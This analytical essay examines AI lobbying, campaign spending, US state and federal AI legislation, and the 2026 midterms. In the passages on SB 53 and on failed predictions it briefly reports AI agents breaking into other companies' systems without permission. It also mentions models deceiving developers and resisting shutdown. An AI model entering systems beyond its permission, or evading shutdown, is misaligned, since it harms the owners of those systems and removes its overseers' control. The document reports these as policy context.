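British technology ministers mostly meet companies when they discuss AI with outsiders. In the United States, two political networks that got much of their money from the tech industry spent well over $100 million on the 2026 elections. They wanted opposite things, and the one asking for stricter rules spent more, so it is hard to blame this kind of money for weak AI rules.

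Lobbyists and donors influence lawmakers in three main ways. They can meet officials in person to make their case. They can pose an electoral threat, because they might pay for an opponent's advertising. They can also supply draft text or expertise to an office with no AI specialist, which may feel more like help than pressure. Disclosure laws reveal a lot about campaign spending, much less about meetings, and almost nothing about who wrote the first draft of a bill.

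### Meetings and lobbying budgets

For their assessment of ControlAI, lgonza and a co-author reviewed the British government's published records for October 2024 to December 2025 and found at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI. The lead department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), held 314 of these, or about five a week. Industry voices outnumbered all others there by 8.7 to 1. Google and its AI division DeepMind had 37 meetings with DSIT, compared with 28 for all non-industry voices combined. ControlAI had about one meeting with a minister across all departments.

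The authors' ties to ControlAI gave them a reason to make its opponents look powerful. Anyone can check their count of meetings against the public records, but doing so takes some judgment. DSIT's (2025) list for January to March 2025 gives only the minister, date, organization and a short purpose for each meeting. It has separate lines on January 6 for Anthropic, AMD and Microsoft, all for the same series of talks about the government's AI plan, so one round of consultation can add several meetings to the total.

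The true amount of contact is probably higher, because the records leave out informal conversations and meetings with ministers' political advisers or ordinary members of Parliament. Democracy for Sale's *Revealed* counted officials as well as ministers and found 161 meetings with tech companies and their lobby groups in the second half of 2024, though some may not have been about AI.

The same pattern appears in other industries. The banks HSBC and Barclays together met Treasury ministers more often than all civil society, consumer and public interest groups combined, according to Spotlight on Corruption's *Levelling the playing field* (2025). Britain nevertheless regulates banks in great detail, so ministers can meet often with an industry and still impose strict rules on it.

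A meeting also doesn't show that anyone changed the minister's mind. The minister may have been seeking investment, asking about a security failure or announcing a rule the company would oppose. Detecting influence requires knowing what the government planned before the meeting, what the company asked for and what the government then did, none of which appears in a one-line statement of the meeting's purpose.

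American lobbying disclosures show how much a company spent and which subjects it lobbied on, but not which side it took or how much it spent on each subject. Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* reports that Meta spent $5.8 million, Nvidia $1.9 million, Anthropic $1.01 million and OpenAI $920,000 in what appears to be the third quarter of 2025. Nvidia had spent only $80,000 in the same quarter a year earlier. Adding the four companies' figures together would be misleading, because Anthropic often lobbies for rules that others in the industry oppose.

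### A super PAC and its first target

The super PAC Leading the Future launched in August 2025 to support candidates who want light national rules for AI in place of differing state laws. It took its method from Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars in 2024 opposing the industry's critics and supporting its allies in both parties. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of a large venture capital firm, gave Leading the Future $12.5 million each, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave it $25 million.

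Campaign spending is the best documented of the three routes, but it is still only partly visible. The network said it raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 (NOTUS, 2026), but the super PAC filings show only $50.8 million. Nonprofit affiliates, which can run issue ads without naming their donors, probably hold part of the difference. The network also moved more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), and a watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

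A rival network, Public First, started a few months later to support stricter rules. Amodei gave it $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to a nonprofit connected with it, on the condition that the money not go toward elections. Such a gift can still free up money for campaigns, since a group with several donors can use it to pay for salaries and research and spend other donors' money on elections.

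Leading the Future chose Alex Bores as its first target. Bores, a member of New York's state assembly, had written the state's AI safety law and was running for Congress in a Manhattan district where the Democratic primary would effectively decide the winner. Leading the Future's network spent about $8 million against him, and Public First's network spent about $15 million for him. Micah Lasher beat him in the primary on June 23, 2026, by 39% to 35% with 85% of votes counted, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026).

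AI money spent supporting Bores, a lawmaker who had regulated AI, was nearly twice the amount spent opposing him, so his defeat can't simply be attributed to AI money. HR News' *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026) reports that Lasher also had the endorsements of the governor and the retiring congressman, and $10 million of help from a super PAC backed by the former mayor Michael Bloomberg. In total, roughly $15 million was spent on Bores's side and $18 million on Lasher's, and Lasher might have won even if nobody had spent anything.

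The attack may have helped Bores by letting him run as an enemy of the AI industry. It also cost Leading the Future funding. After the primary, OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew a further $25 million he had planned to give. In October, Ron Conway, the only Democratic funder the super PAC had named, said he would not donate again.

### The November results

Little AI money went to close general-election races. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis of federal election filings for the Intercept, found that the two networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries and put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races. In late October, Leading the Future still had $34 million on hand.

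Sledge's explanation is that the super PACs had noticed how unpopular AI had become. But according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, Leading the Future says primaries are a better place to spend because money does more there to make a candidate known. Both explanations predict the same pattern, so we can't tell from the filings which is right.

The table compares the two networks, mainly using figures from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

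| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light national rules | Stricter rules |
| Spending on the 2026 elections | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Spending on the Bores primary | About $8 million against him | About $15 million for him |
| Backed candidates who won seats in Congress | At least 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

Many of the candidates Leading the Future backed were in safe seats, so its 41 wins don't show that its money had an effect. For example, if 40 of its candidates each had a 95% chance of winning without its help and 8 each had a 40% chance, about 41 (38 + 3.2) would win on average even if its money had no effect.

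Its losses are also hard to interpret. Its largest expenditure in the general election supported Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, who lost a state that Trump had carried by 18 points. Democrats also won Senate seats in Kansas and Texas that year, so Graham might have lost regardless of who the donors were. Several Republicans backed by Public First lost too, which suggests that a candidate's party mattered more than which side of the AI industry funded the campaign.

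White (2026) reports in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* that crypto and AI super PACs backed the losing side in nine of the first 12 competitive races called, spending $74.7 million on those campaigns. More than $64 million of that was crypto money spent in Ohio, where Sherrod Brown won anyway. This is strong evidence that heavy spending can fail to defeat a candidate, but much weaker evidence about the effect of AI money.

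### Did AI decide any votes?

Observers mostly agree that AI mattered in the November 2026 midterms but did not decide the result. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), calls it a newly prominent issue among many factors. Hashim (2026), in the Transformer newsletter article *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judges that it did not decide people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

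When a New York Times/Siena poll asked voters to name their most important issue in their own words, fewer than 0.5% named AI or data centers, according to *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). When an exit poll asked about the subject directly, 56% called AI and data centers crucial or a major factor, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. Only voters who name the issue unprompted are likely to change sides over AI.

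AI money may itself put voters off. Data for Progress, a progressive polling group, surveyed more than 3,000 likely voters, and about three-quarters said support from AI super PACs would make them less likely to back a candidate, according to the news site Arab48 (2026).

The real effect is probably much smaller. Voters would have to learn who paid for an ad, and the networks' committees have names like "Think Big" and "Jobs and Democracy," which don't mention AI. A loyal Republican may also dislike a Republican candidate's donors and still vote for that candidate over a Democrat. A better test would show everyone the same ad, tell only half of them who the donors were, and then ask how they would vote. If voters dislike all AI money, Anthropic's would also hurt the candidates it supports.

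### Money that never has to move

Electoral threats can influence lawmakers without deciding an election. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of the industry, says Leading the Future set out to frighten lawmakers away from AI safety altogether. If she is right, some bills were never introduced and so appear in no record, and the $34 million the group had not spent helped deter lawmakers.

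That sum would pay for about four more campaigns like the one against Bores. Congress has 535 voting members, so if the targets were random, each would have less than a 1% chance of being targeted. But every bill needs a lead sponsor. If a super PAC regularly attacked lead sponsors, anyone considering that role would face a serious risk, and if nobody took it, other members would have no bill to support. Choosing Bores, who wrote New York's law, fits that strategy.

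The November results probably weakened the threat from the industry's super PACs. Hashim expects members of Congress to fear them less. Alex Jacquez of the Groundwork Collective, a progressive advocacy group, thinks members will be far more afraid of angering voters over AI than of pro-AI spending. Both are predictions, and Jacquez has an interest in lawmakers believing his. But if Ellen Marsh was voting against AI testing because of a super PAC, she has less reason to do so now than in June.

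Donors can still benefit from giving to safe candidates, because a senator who wins easily has the same vote as one who wins narrowly. Under the Senate's usual rules, 41 senators can block a bill, and 34 can uphold a president's veto. A group that wants to stop legislation therefore needs support from far fewer senators than one that wants to pass it. White suggests that super PACs give small sums to near-certain winners partly to buy or reward loyalty.

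Campaign spending does not guarantee that a candidate will side with the funders. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on ads supporting Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida. He then supported state AI regulations that the network's funders oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the network's top beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails on AI.

### Who writes the first draft

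Lawmakers' offices that know little about AI need help writing rules for it, and whoever helps can shape the rules. A lawmaker who wants to require testing must decide which models to cover, what the tests should look for and what happens when a model fails. AI companies know the most about these questions, and they also know which wording would be expensive for them.

Outsiders can use this route too. ControlAI, which had hardly any access to ministers, helped draft the British amendment on emergency shutdowns that eleven MPs co-sponsored. The amendment would also require the government to report on possible causes of an AI emergency, including the development of superintelligence. The House of Commons had not yet considered the amendment when lgonza and the co-author published their assessment in May 2026.

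Another way to get expertise into a legislature is to elect people who already have it. Public First helped elect Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado to the House, and both had written major state AI laws. They should need less help than most of their colleagues reading a company's draft.

The clearest American case of a company supplying lawmakers with bill text became public on October 16, 2026, when Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would not have required outside evaluators to have a license. The government would have had to convince a court that a model posed an imminent risk of catastrophe before blocking it. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web, and Anthropic promised to rewrite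 the part about state laws because it was "not precise enough".

The wording of the court requirement could determine whether a dangerous model is stopped. Suppose tests suggest a 5% chance that a new model would help someone cause a catastrophe within two years. Most people would want to stop the model, but a judge might well decide that the danger was not imminent.

In November, Amodei publicly proposed a stricter plan. Besides the risk assessments and outside testing described earlier, it would let the government block risky training and have developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The bill may have been weaker because Anthropic asks for less in private than in public. It is equally possible that the company changed its position after the criticism in October, or that it wrote the bill to suit what Congress seemed willing to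 pass.

### Two kinds of capture

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". Within two months, critics had accused Anthropic both of wanting rules that were too weak and of wanting rules that would serve it too well, either of which can result from regulatory capture.

Rules become too weak when companies persuade lawmakers to remove the provisions that would constrain the companies, leaving something that looks like oversight. A law might require a safety plan but give nobody the power to reject a bad one. If it also overrode stricter state laws, the public could be less protected than before.

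Rules shut out newcomers when only established companies can afford to comply. Suppose testing and paperwork cost $20 million a year. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, so complying would cost it about 0.06% of its revenue at that rate. It would cost a startup with $50 million in annual revenue 40%. The established company might willingly pay $20 million to keep such a competitor out.

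Exempting small developers would solve that problem, but critics could then call the law weak for leaving some dangerous models uncovered. Readers may therefore not be able to tell from a rule's text what its supporters want. The waiting period in Amodei's plan is similarly ambiguous. A wait that applied only to the strongest models would help competitors catch up with the leader, while a wait for every developer would roughly preserve the leader's advantage.

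Congress could learn something about a company's motives by amending a bill and seeing whether the company still supports it. If members exempted small developers, a company that wanted protection from rivals should lose interest, while one that wanted weak rules shouldn't mind. If members instead gave the government more power to block dangerous models, the company that wanted weak rules should object. A company that mainly wanted safety might accept both changes, although it could reasonably oppose exempting small developers that build dangerous models.

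Share prices might also help distinguish a law that shuts out newcomers from a toothless one. When a law that shuts out newcomers becomes more likely to pass, established companies' shares should rise and their smaller competitors' should fall. News of a toothless law should barely move either. After a law passes, researchers could count how many new developers enter the market and how often regulators delay or change a model. A low number of delays would be ambiguous, because companies that expect an inspection may fix problems early.

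None of these tests would show whether a rule is good for the public. A testing law could protect millions of people and also enrich Anthropic. Leading the Future's donors have money at stake too, and the national framework they want would remove state laws their companies would otherwise have to obey.

### Money and votes

Suppose 90% of the lawmakers a super PAC supports vote against AI testing, compared with 45% of the rest. The money may have influenced their votes, or the super PAC may have picked people who already opposed testing. Comparing each lawmaker's votes before and after the money arrived would be better, though a donor may also give because a politician is already changing their mind.

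The super PAC Leading the Future can't explain why Congress went nearly three years after the release of ChatGPT without passing a comprehensive AI law, because the group did not exist until August 2025. Ordinary lobbying could explain part of the delay, and so could the concentrated interests in the models discussed earlier. But OpenAI and Anthropic were still small spenders, and their totals of about $1 million each in a single quarter of 2025 were records for both companies.

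Public First's larger budget also makes it harder to argue that the richer side simply wins. Money may be more effective at stopping bills than at passing them, in which case supporters of new laws would have to spend much more to get the same result. Or the 2026 spending may be too recent to have affected legislation, since the members it helped elect don't take their seats until January 2027.

Bills that lawmakers abandon before introducing them are the hardest part of this to study. In Congress, professional drafters turn a member's idea into legal text, and they keep unfinished drafts confidential. With the members' permission, a researcher could count how many AI bills stopped at that stage before and after August 2025, and check whether members with difficult primaries dropped them more often. Without such data, researchers can't distinguish lawmakers who dropped an AI bill for fear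 of a super PAC from those who never considered one.

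## The record of AI rule-making since 2023

Politicians who vote on, sign or veto a bill do so in public and usually give reasons. Those reasons may be pretexts, but anyone can compare them with what the politicians did next.

### California's veto and the law that followed

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm and created a state board to oversee them. It would also have required developers to be able to turn off the models they controlled (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). The bill passed the Assembly 49–15 (Senator Scott Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*) and the Senate 29–9. Wiener, who wrote the bill, said it would make the safety tests that companies had already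 promised President Biden a legal requirement. Supporters included Elon Musk, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and former OpenAI employees (CalMatters, 2024).

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a "false sense of security" if smaller ones turned out to be just as dangerous. He also objected that it held large models to the same strict standards regardless of how people used them.

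SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, doesn't cover smaller models or concentrate on risky uses, which suggests that his stated objections were not his main reasons for the veto. It applies to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and its full duties fall only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Its main difference from SB 1047 is that it requires much less of these developers. Lawmakers also weakened SB 53 before passing it, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the changes they made to satisfy opponents.

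| Provision | Earlier version of SB 53 | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | Not required |
| Annual revenue at which full duties apply | $100 million | $500 million |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Whistleblower protection for contractors | Yes | No |
| Risk assessments of models used inside the company | Public | Confidential summaries sent to the state |

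Large developers must still publish how they manage catastrophic risks, but the law sets no standard for how well they must manage them. Anthropic took in $1 million about every 16 minutes in the first half of 2026, so bad publicity is probably a stronger deterrent than the fine.

Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. But losing control of a model counts only if someone is hurt or killed. Without injuries, an attack like the one OpenAI's agents made on Hugging Face would probably count only if the model had also deceived its developer in a way that made a catastrophe more likely.

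Industry pressure explains this sequence better than Newsom's stated objections do. Anthropic supported SB 53, and Meta called it "a positive step", according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. Still, Newsom's decisions are defensible. He had asked for rules based on evidence, and an expert group he convened recommended greater transparency in June 2025. A law that only requires disclosure is also less likely to give people a false sense of security, because it promises less. Fortune (2024) points out that Fei-Fei Li, whom Newsom chose to lead the group, had publicly opposed SB 1047 and that her AI startup had raised $230 million. Her advice may have been good, but Newsom could have guessed that it would be milder than the bill he had vetoed.

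California's legislature passed both SB 1047 and SB 53 by wide margins, so voters' ignorance and lawmakers' silence explain little about what happened to the bills. The final votes on SB 53 were 59–7 in the Assembly and 29–8 in the Senate, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). SB 1047 failed in 2024 because Governor Newsom vetoed it. An override required two-thirds of each chamber, and the bill's 49 votes in the Assembly were five short of that.

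New York followed a similar course. The legislature's version of the RAISE Act would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that removed this ban and brought the law close to California's. New York's law is stricter in at least one way, because developers must report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

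### A ban on state laws fails

In 2025, the House put a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws into President Trump's budget bill. The moratorium was the top priority for companies including Microsoft and Meta, and the White House advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios supported it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). The Senate voted 99–1 to remove it on July 1.

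The moratorium had opponents in both parties. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a press release from the Democrats who led the opposition, lists 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general among the opponents. The Senate's version would have made states choose between enforcing their AI laws and receiving money from a $42 billion broadband program, so governors had a reason to object even if they had no views on AI.

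Fewer senators disliked the moratorium than the vote suggests. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican opponent, had agreed with Ted Cruz, its chief Senate backer, to shorten it to five years and exempt some state laws, according to Inside Privacy. After that deal collapsed, the moratorium had no chance, and even Cruz voted to remove it. Some of the other 98 senators may also have voted that way to avoid being on the losing side.

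Few of the stated reasons for opposing the moratorium concerned catastrophe. Republican opponents talked about deepfakes, jobs and the rights of state governments, according to The Markup (2025), and Blackburn was worried about children's safety online. State rules on frontier models survived largely because the moratorium also threatened more popular laws. Advocates of AI safety policy might take this as a reason to seek allies with other concerns.

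Trump then acted without Congress. In December 2025, he signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws the administration disliked. But an executive order can't repeal a state law. Hochul signed New York's about a week later, and California's took effect in January. In March 2026, the White House sent Congress a framework for legislation. According to AP's summary, it covers children, electricity prices, intellectual property, censorship and education, but not severe harm from advanced AI.

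The failure to override state laws may have made a federal safety law more likely, because companies that want a single set of national rules now have a reason to accept federal requirements in exchange. Nat Purser, who works for an institute that wants mandatory audits of frontier developers, told AP that the states' activity was one reason she was more optimistic about federal regulation than a year earlier.

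### The Senate talks

In September 2026, Senators Cruz, John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, tried to negotiate an exchange of this kind. Their draft would have given developers a "duty of care" to prevent catastrophic risks and let the government block unsafe models, subject to challenge in court. It would also have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on some of the same risks, according to Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. A later version let the commerce secretary send government auditors to test companies' products.

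The talks made little progress. On September 11, Gold reported that the negotiators disagreed about how far the bill should go (*Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, 2026). Three days later, Trump said that existing powers were already adequate, which suggested that he wouldn't sign it. On September 29, Cruz and Klobuchar said the talks were at a standstill (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). Cruz said he was frustrated, but in November, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*, he said he hoped both parties could find common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress.

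Complacency and fear of ridicule don't explain this case well, since all three senators said publicly that they wanted protection against the worst risks. They disagreed about the bill's contents and had reasons to wait, which is compatible with both sides believing every warning about AI. A senator who makes a painful concession gains nothing if the president vetoes the bill, and Democrats who expected to do well in November could hope for better terms in January.

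The House was due to meet for only one week before the election, so the calendar was a real constraint then, but it is a weaker excuse for what happened afterwards. On November 9, the Senate voted 73–25 to advance a bill that would speed up federal permits and protect electricity customers from the cost of data centers, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The Senate had time for a problem that voters can see on their electricity bills, though the legislation also had an agreed text and benefits for developers.

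Democrats' gains in November make a safety bill easier to pass, but the president could still veto it. They will have 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House, according to Lau and colleagues. If every Democrat voted for the bill, supporters would need 4 Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. To override a veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republicans in the House.

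### A ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would prohibit the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency was in place to protect the public. The bill had not become law as of December, when Sanders called AI a national emergency in a speech to the Senate.

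Crowell & Moring explain that the bill's signs of superintelligence include the ability to speed up AI research, to enter secured computer systems without permission and to keep running when someone tries to shut it down. AI already speeds up AI research, and OpenAI's agents have broken into another company's systems. Depending on how many of the criteria a model has to meet, the ban could cover models that millions of people use at work, so Ellen Marsh could vote against the bill even if she were terrified of superintelligence.

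Marsh's votes on narrower bills would show more about her reasons. Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to shut their systems down. The FRONTIER Act, with 11 co-sponsors from both parties, would require audits and incident reports and let the commerce secretary suspend work on a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Marsh might support either bill if she thinks the ban is too broad, but if she fears a super PAC, she will probably oppose both as well as the ban.

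### One president's signature

Federal policy has depended heavily on President Trump, whose public statements changed several times in 2026. In June, apparently in response to the hacking abilities of new models, he ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Business Standard's *Sick conspiracy against AI, data centres* reports that on September 14, two days after Amodei's essay calling for a slowdown, Trump posted that AI destroying humanity was a "HOAX" and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

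Fifteen days after the "hoax" post, he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The companies promised four things:

- internal controls that monitor models for dangerous abilities and stop them from hacking
- an internal team to check those controls
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a committee of the board to oversee all of this

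The chief executives of Microsoft and AMD attended but did not sign the Accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. On paper, the Accord goes further than California's SB 53 in one way, because it includes the outside audits that lawmakers had removed from that law. But it creates no legal duties, and Trump called it "morally binding", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

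On October 4, Trump announced a task force to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about February 1, 2027. In early November he said he didn't mind guardrails. Later that month, in Shenzhen, he said that AI had "some bad elements" but that the United States opposed anything that would "control or stifle" it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. On December 3, officials and the six companies agreed that each company would hire an outside auditor by December 31 and have minimum standards for its internal controls by January 31, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

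Trump's language changed much more than his policy between September 14 and 29. Every step from June to December left the companies to act voluntarily. Two days before the "hoax" post, Sacks had told companies to "go ahead and pace the frontier" themselves, according to The Independent News' *Trump dismisses AI safety concerns as ‘hoax’*. This suggests that Trump consistently opposed new laws, and that the Accord let him respond to public alarm without a new law.

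Several motives would produce the same policy. Trump sees the AI industry as vital to competition with China and to the stock market, according to AP. He may also think the warnings are exaggerated, or dislike laws that limit his discretion. His administration has been willing to act against an AI company, and temporarily banned one of Anthropic's advanced models. A president who relies on existing powers can choose which company to restrain and when, while a statute would set rules in advance for all companies, including those he likes.

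Relying on one leader is fast. Six rival companies agreed to outside audits 17 days after Amodei's essay, while Congress had passed no comprehensive law in more than three years. But the next leader, or the same one after a change of mind, can drop the arrangement just as quickly. Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI less than 15 months after it was signed. The arrangement is also limited in how it can be enforced. If a company misses the December 31 deadline for hiring an auditor, the White House can complain, but the Accord doesn't empower it to impose a fine.

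### What failed predictions cost

Some politicians dismiss warnings about AI because they remember earlier warnings that came to nothing. Truthout's *Describing Himself as a “Hoax Buster,” Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns* reports that when reporters asked House Speaker Mike Johnson what Trump had meant by "hoax", he said "we've all seen this movie before", with the media and everyone else predicting that we would all be dead in ten years. Trump likewise compared people who worry about AI to people who worry about climate change.

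Critics of AI safety advocates cite biological weapons more than any other example. In July 2023, Amodei told a Senate subcommittee that within two or three years AI might enable many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks. Three years have passed and no such attack has come to light. Several demonstrations from that period impressed officials, but the people running them never checked whether an ordinary internet search would have helped as much. When researchers at RAND, a think tank, made that comparison, teams with a chatbot did not produce significantly better attack plans than teams with only the internet. Their study, published in January 2024, used models far weaker than today's.

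Critics are right that a demonstration without a comparison group is poor evidence. But Amodei predicted an ability, and the absence of attacks doesn't show that nobody has it, since few people want to start an epidemic. Safeguards that companies added after the warnings may also have helped prevent attacks. With these explanations, people who give warnings can explain away almost any year without an attack. If a forecast named a test that novices would pass by a certain date, it would damage credibility less, or deserve to damage it more, depending on whether they passed.

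A warning about AI can merit attention even after several earlier predictions have failed. Suppose an official thinks AI safety advocates are equally likely to be careful, with half their predictions coming true, or careless, with only one in ten coming true. The official should give the first warning a 30% chance of coming true, the next one 24% if the first fails, and a sixth one 12% if all five before it fail. A 12% chance is still high enough to take seriously if the warning is about thousands of deaths.

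The result depends on how often careless advocates' predictions come true. If only one in 1,000 does, five failures bring the official's estimate below 2%. Johnson's remark makes sense for someone who thinks alarmists are almost never right, but it would be a poor rule for someone who thinks they exaggerate real dangers.

Warnings that AI agents might break into other people's systems have proved much more accurate than warnings about biological weapons. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic has reported four cases in which its models entered outside systems without permission, and Meta has disclosed a testing incident, according to Infosecurity Magazine. An official who judges all the warnings together will underrate the risk of hacking because of the record on biology, or misjudge the biological risk because of the record on hacking.

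Critics also suspect that AI companies' warnings are self-serving. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. Vice President JD Vance said it was a "bit weird" that so many AI companies were begging for regulation, according to Financial Express' *‘Fear plays into China’s hands’* (2026). AI-related shares fell worldwide on the first trading day after Amodei and others called for a slowdown, as Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* reports. Investors evidently expected the industry as a whole to lose money. This is evidence against the call being a scheme to enrich every AI company, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic hoped to gain on its rivals.

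### Summits, delays and the China argument

In February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, signed a declaration on AI at a summit in Paris. The United States and Britain refused, for different reasons that a count of signatures doesn't show. Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry. The British government said the declaration gave too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

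The European Union's delays to its AI Act are better evidence that detailed rules are hard to write than that Europe has stopped worrying about catastrophe. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing some of the act's duties by up to 16 months, partly because the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow weren't ready. These duties concern uses such as hiring and credit scoring. The rules closest to AI safety policy, which cover developers of the most powerful general models, had already begun to apply in August 2025.

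In Washington, the most common argument against binding rules is that they would let China take the lead. Johnson told CNN that if Congress raced to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China". Sacks thought China "very unlikely" to join a global agreement. The argument holds only if the rule would slow American developers, China would not slow down too, and the delay would be long enough to matter.

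On the third argument, Trump said in September that the United States was ahead "by at least a year, maybe a year and a half", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. If he is right, one of the 60-to-90-day waits that Amodei proposes would use up between a sixth and a quarter of a one-year lead. Four of the longer waits would use up all of it, if Chinese developers kept going at the same speed and nothing else changed. This makes the argument a serious objection to repeated pauses. It has much less force against incident reports or audits that take place while work continues, and politicians rarely make that distinction when they use the argument.

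People who oppose safety rules because of China should also want to keep advanced chips from China, so chip policy is one way to test their sincerity. The Trump administration's record is mixed. It tightened its export rules on November 16 to stop Chinese companies from renting restricted chips in other countries. But it allows some sales of Nvidia's second-tier H200 chip, and Trump has suggested that China might be allowed to buy the more advanced Blackwell chips in two or three years, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

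Meanwhile, the United States and China held their first dialogue on AI under their trade consultations in September 2026, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. At a summit in Washington later that month, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to hold a separate dialogue by November. After the two leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation" should begin without a person involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. No written statement from the talks includes this. Biden and Xi reached a narrower understanding in 2024, that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, but both governments put it in writing.

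These talks disprove the claim that China won't discuss AI risk, but they are little evidence of whether it would accept limits on development. In the race described earlier, even two developers who meant to keep racing would benefit from a hotline, because neither wants an accident to be mistaken for an attack. Trump also said at the September summit that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". A better test would be an agreement that slows both countries and lets each inspect the other.

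The talks also depend on Trump and Xi personally, and Trump has two years left in office. In Shenzhen, he told Xi that their countries would "never have a problem" while they were both in power. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, both leaders appeared to rely heavily on their personal rapport.

### Where governments moved quickly

Several quick decisions count against the view that governments cannot act on AI in time. Biden issued his executive order 11 months after the release of ChatGPT. The export rule of November 16 came 18 days after a news report that a suspected Chinese agent had close ties to Nvidia's chief executive. Officials may have begun work on the rule earlier, but the episode shows that the US government can issue binding rules on AI hardware within weeks of a scandal.

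The executive branch made all of these decisions and didn't need to assemble a majority. The export rule also involved a foreign opponent and a scandal that any voter could understand. If public ignorance or officials' poor judgment were the main obstacle, it should have slowed these decisions too. The difference in speed fits better with how many people must agree before a law can pass, and with how easily they can blame someone for the problem.

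Quick decisions have been easier to undo or ignore than slower ones. California took a year to replace the bill Governor Newsom vetoed, and the replacement, SB 53, was weaker. But the governor who succeeds him in January 2027 cannot repeal it without the legislature.

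## Case histories of earlier technologies

A government's response to a technology in the first four years is a poor guide to the eventual outcome. Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law in the four years since the release of ChatGPT. American health officials cleared leaded gasoline for sale four years after the first warning about it, and the government took another 47 years to start removing the lead. But when two chemists warned that the gas in spray cans could damage the ozone layer, the United States banned nearly all such sprays four years later.

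The cases below include successes, failures and one danger that governments may have regulated too heavily. The delay in each case is the time between a qualified expert's first description of the harm, to a government or in a scientific journal, and the first binding rule that clearly reduced the danger. Both dates are open to argument, sometimes by decades.

### Leaded gasoline

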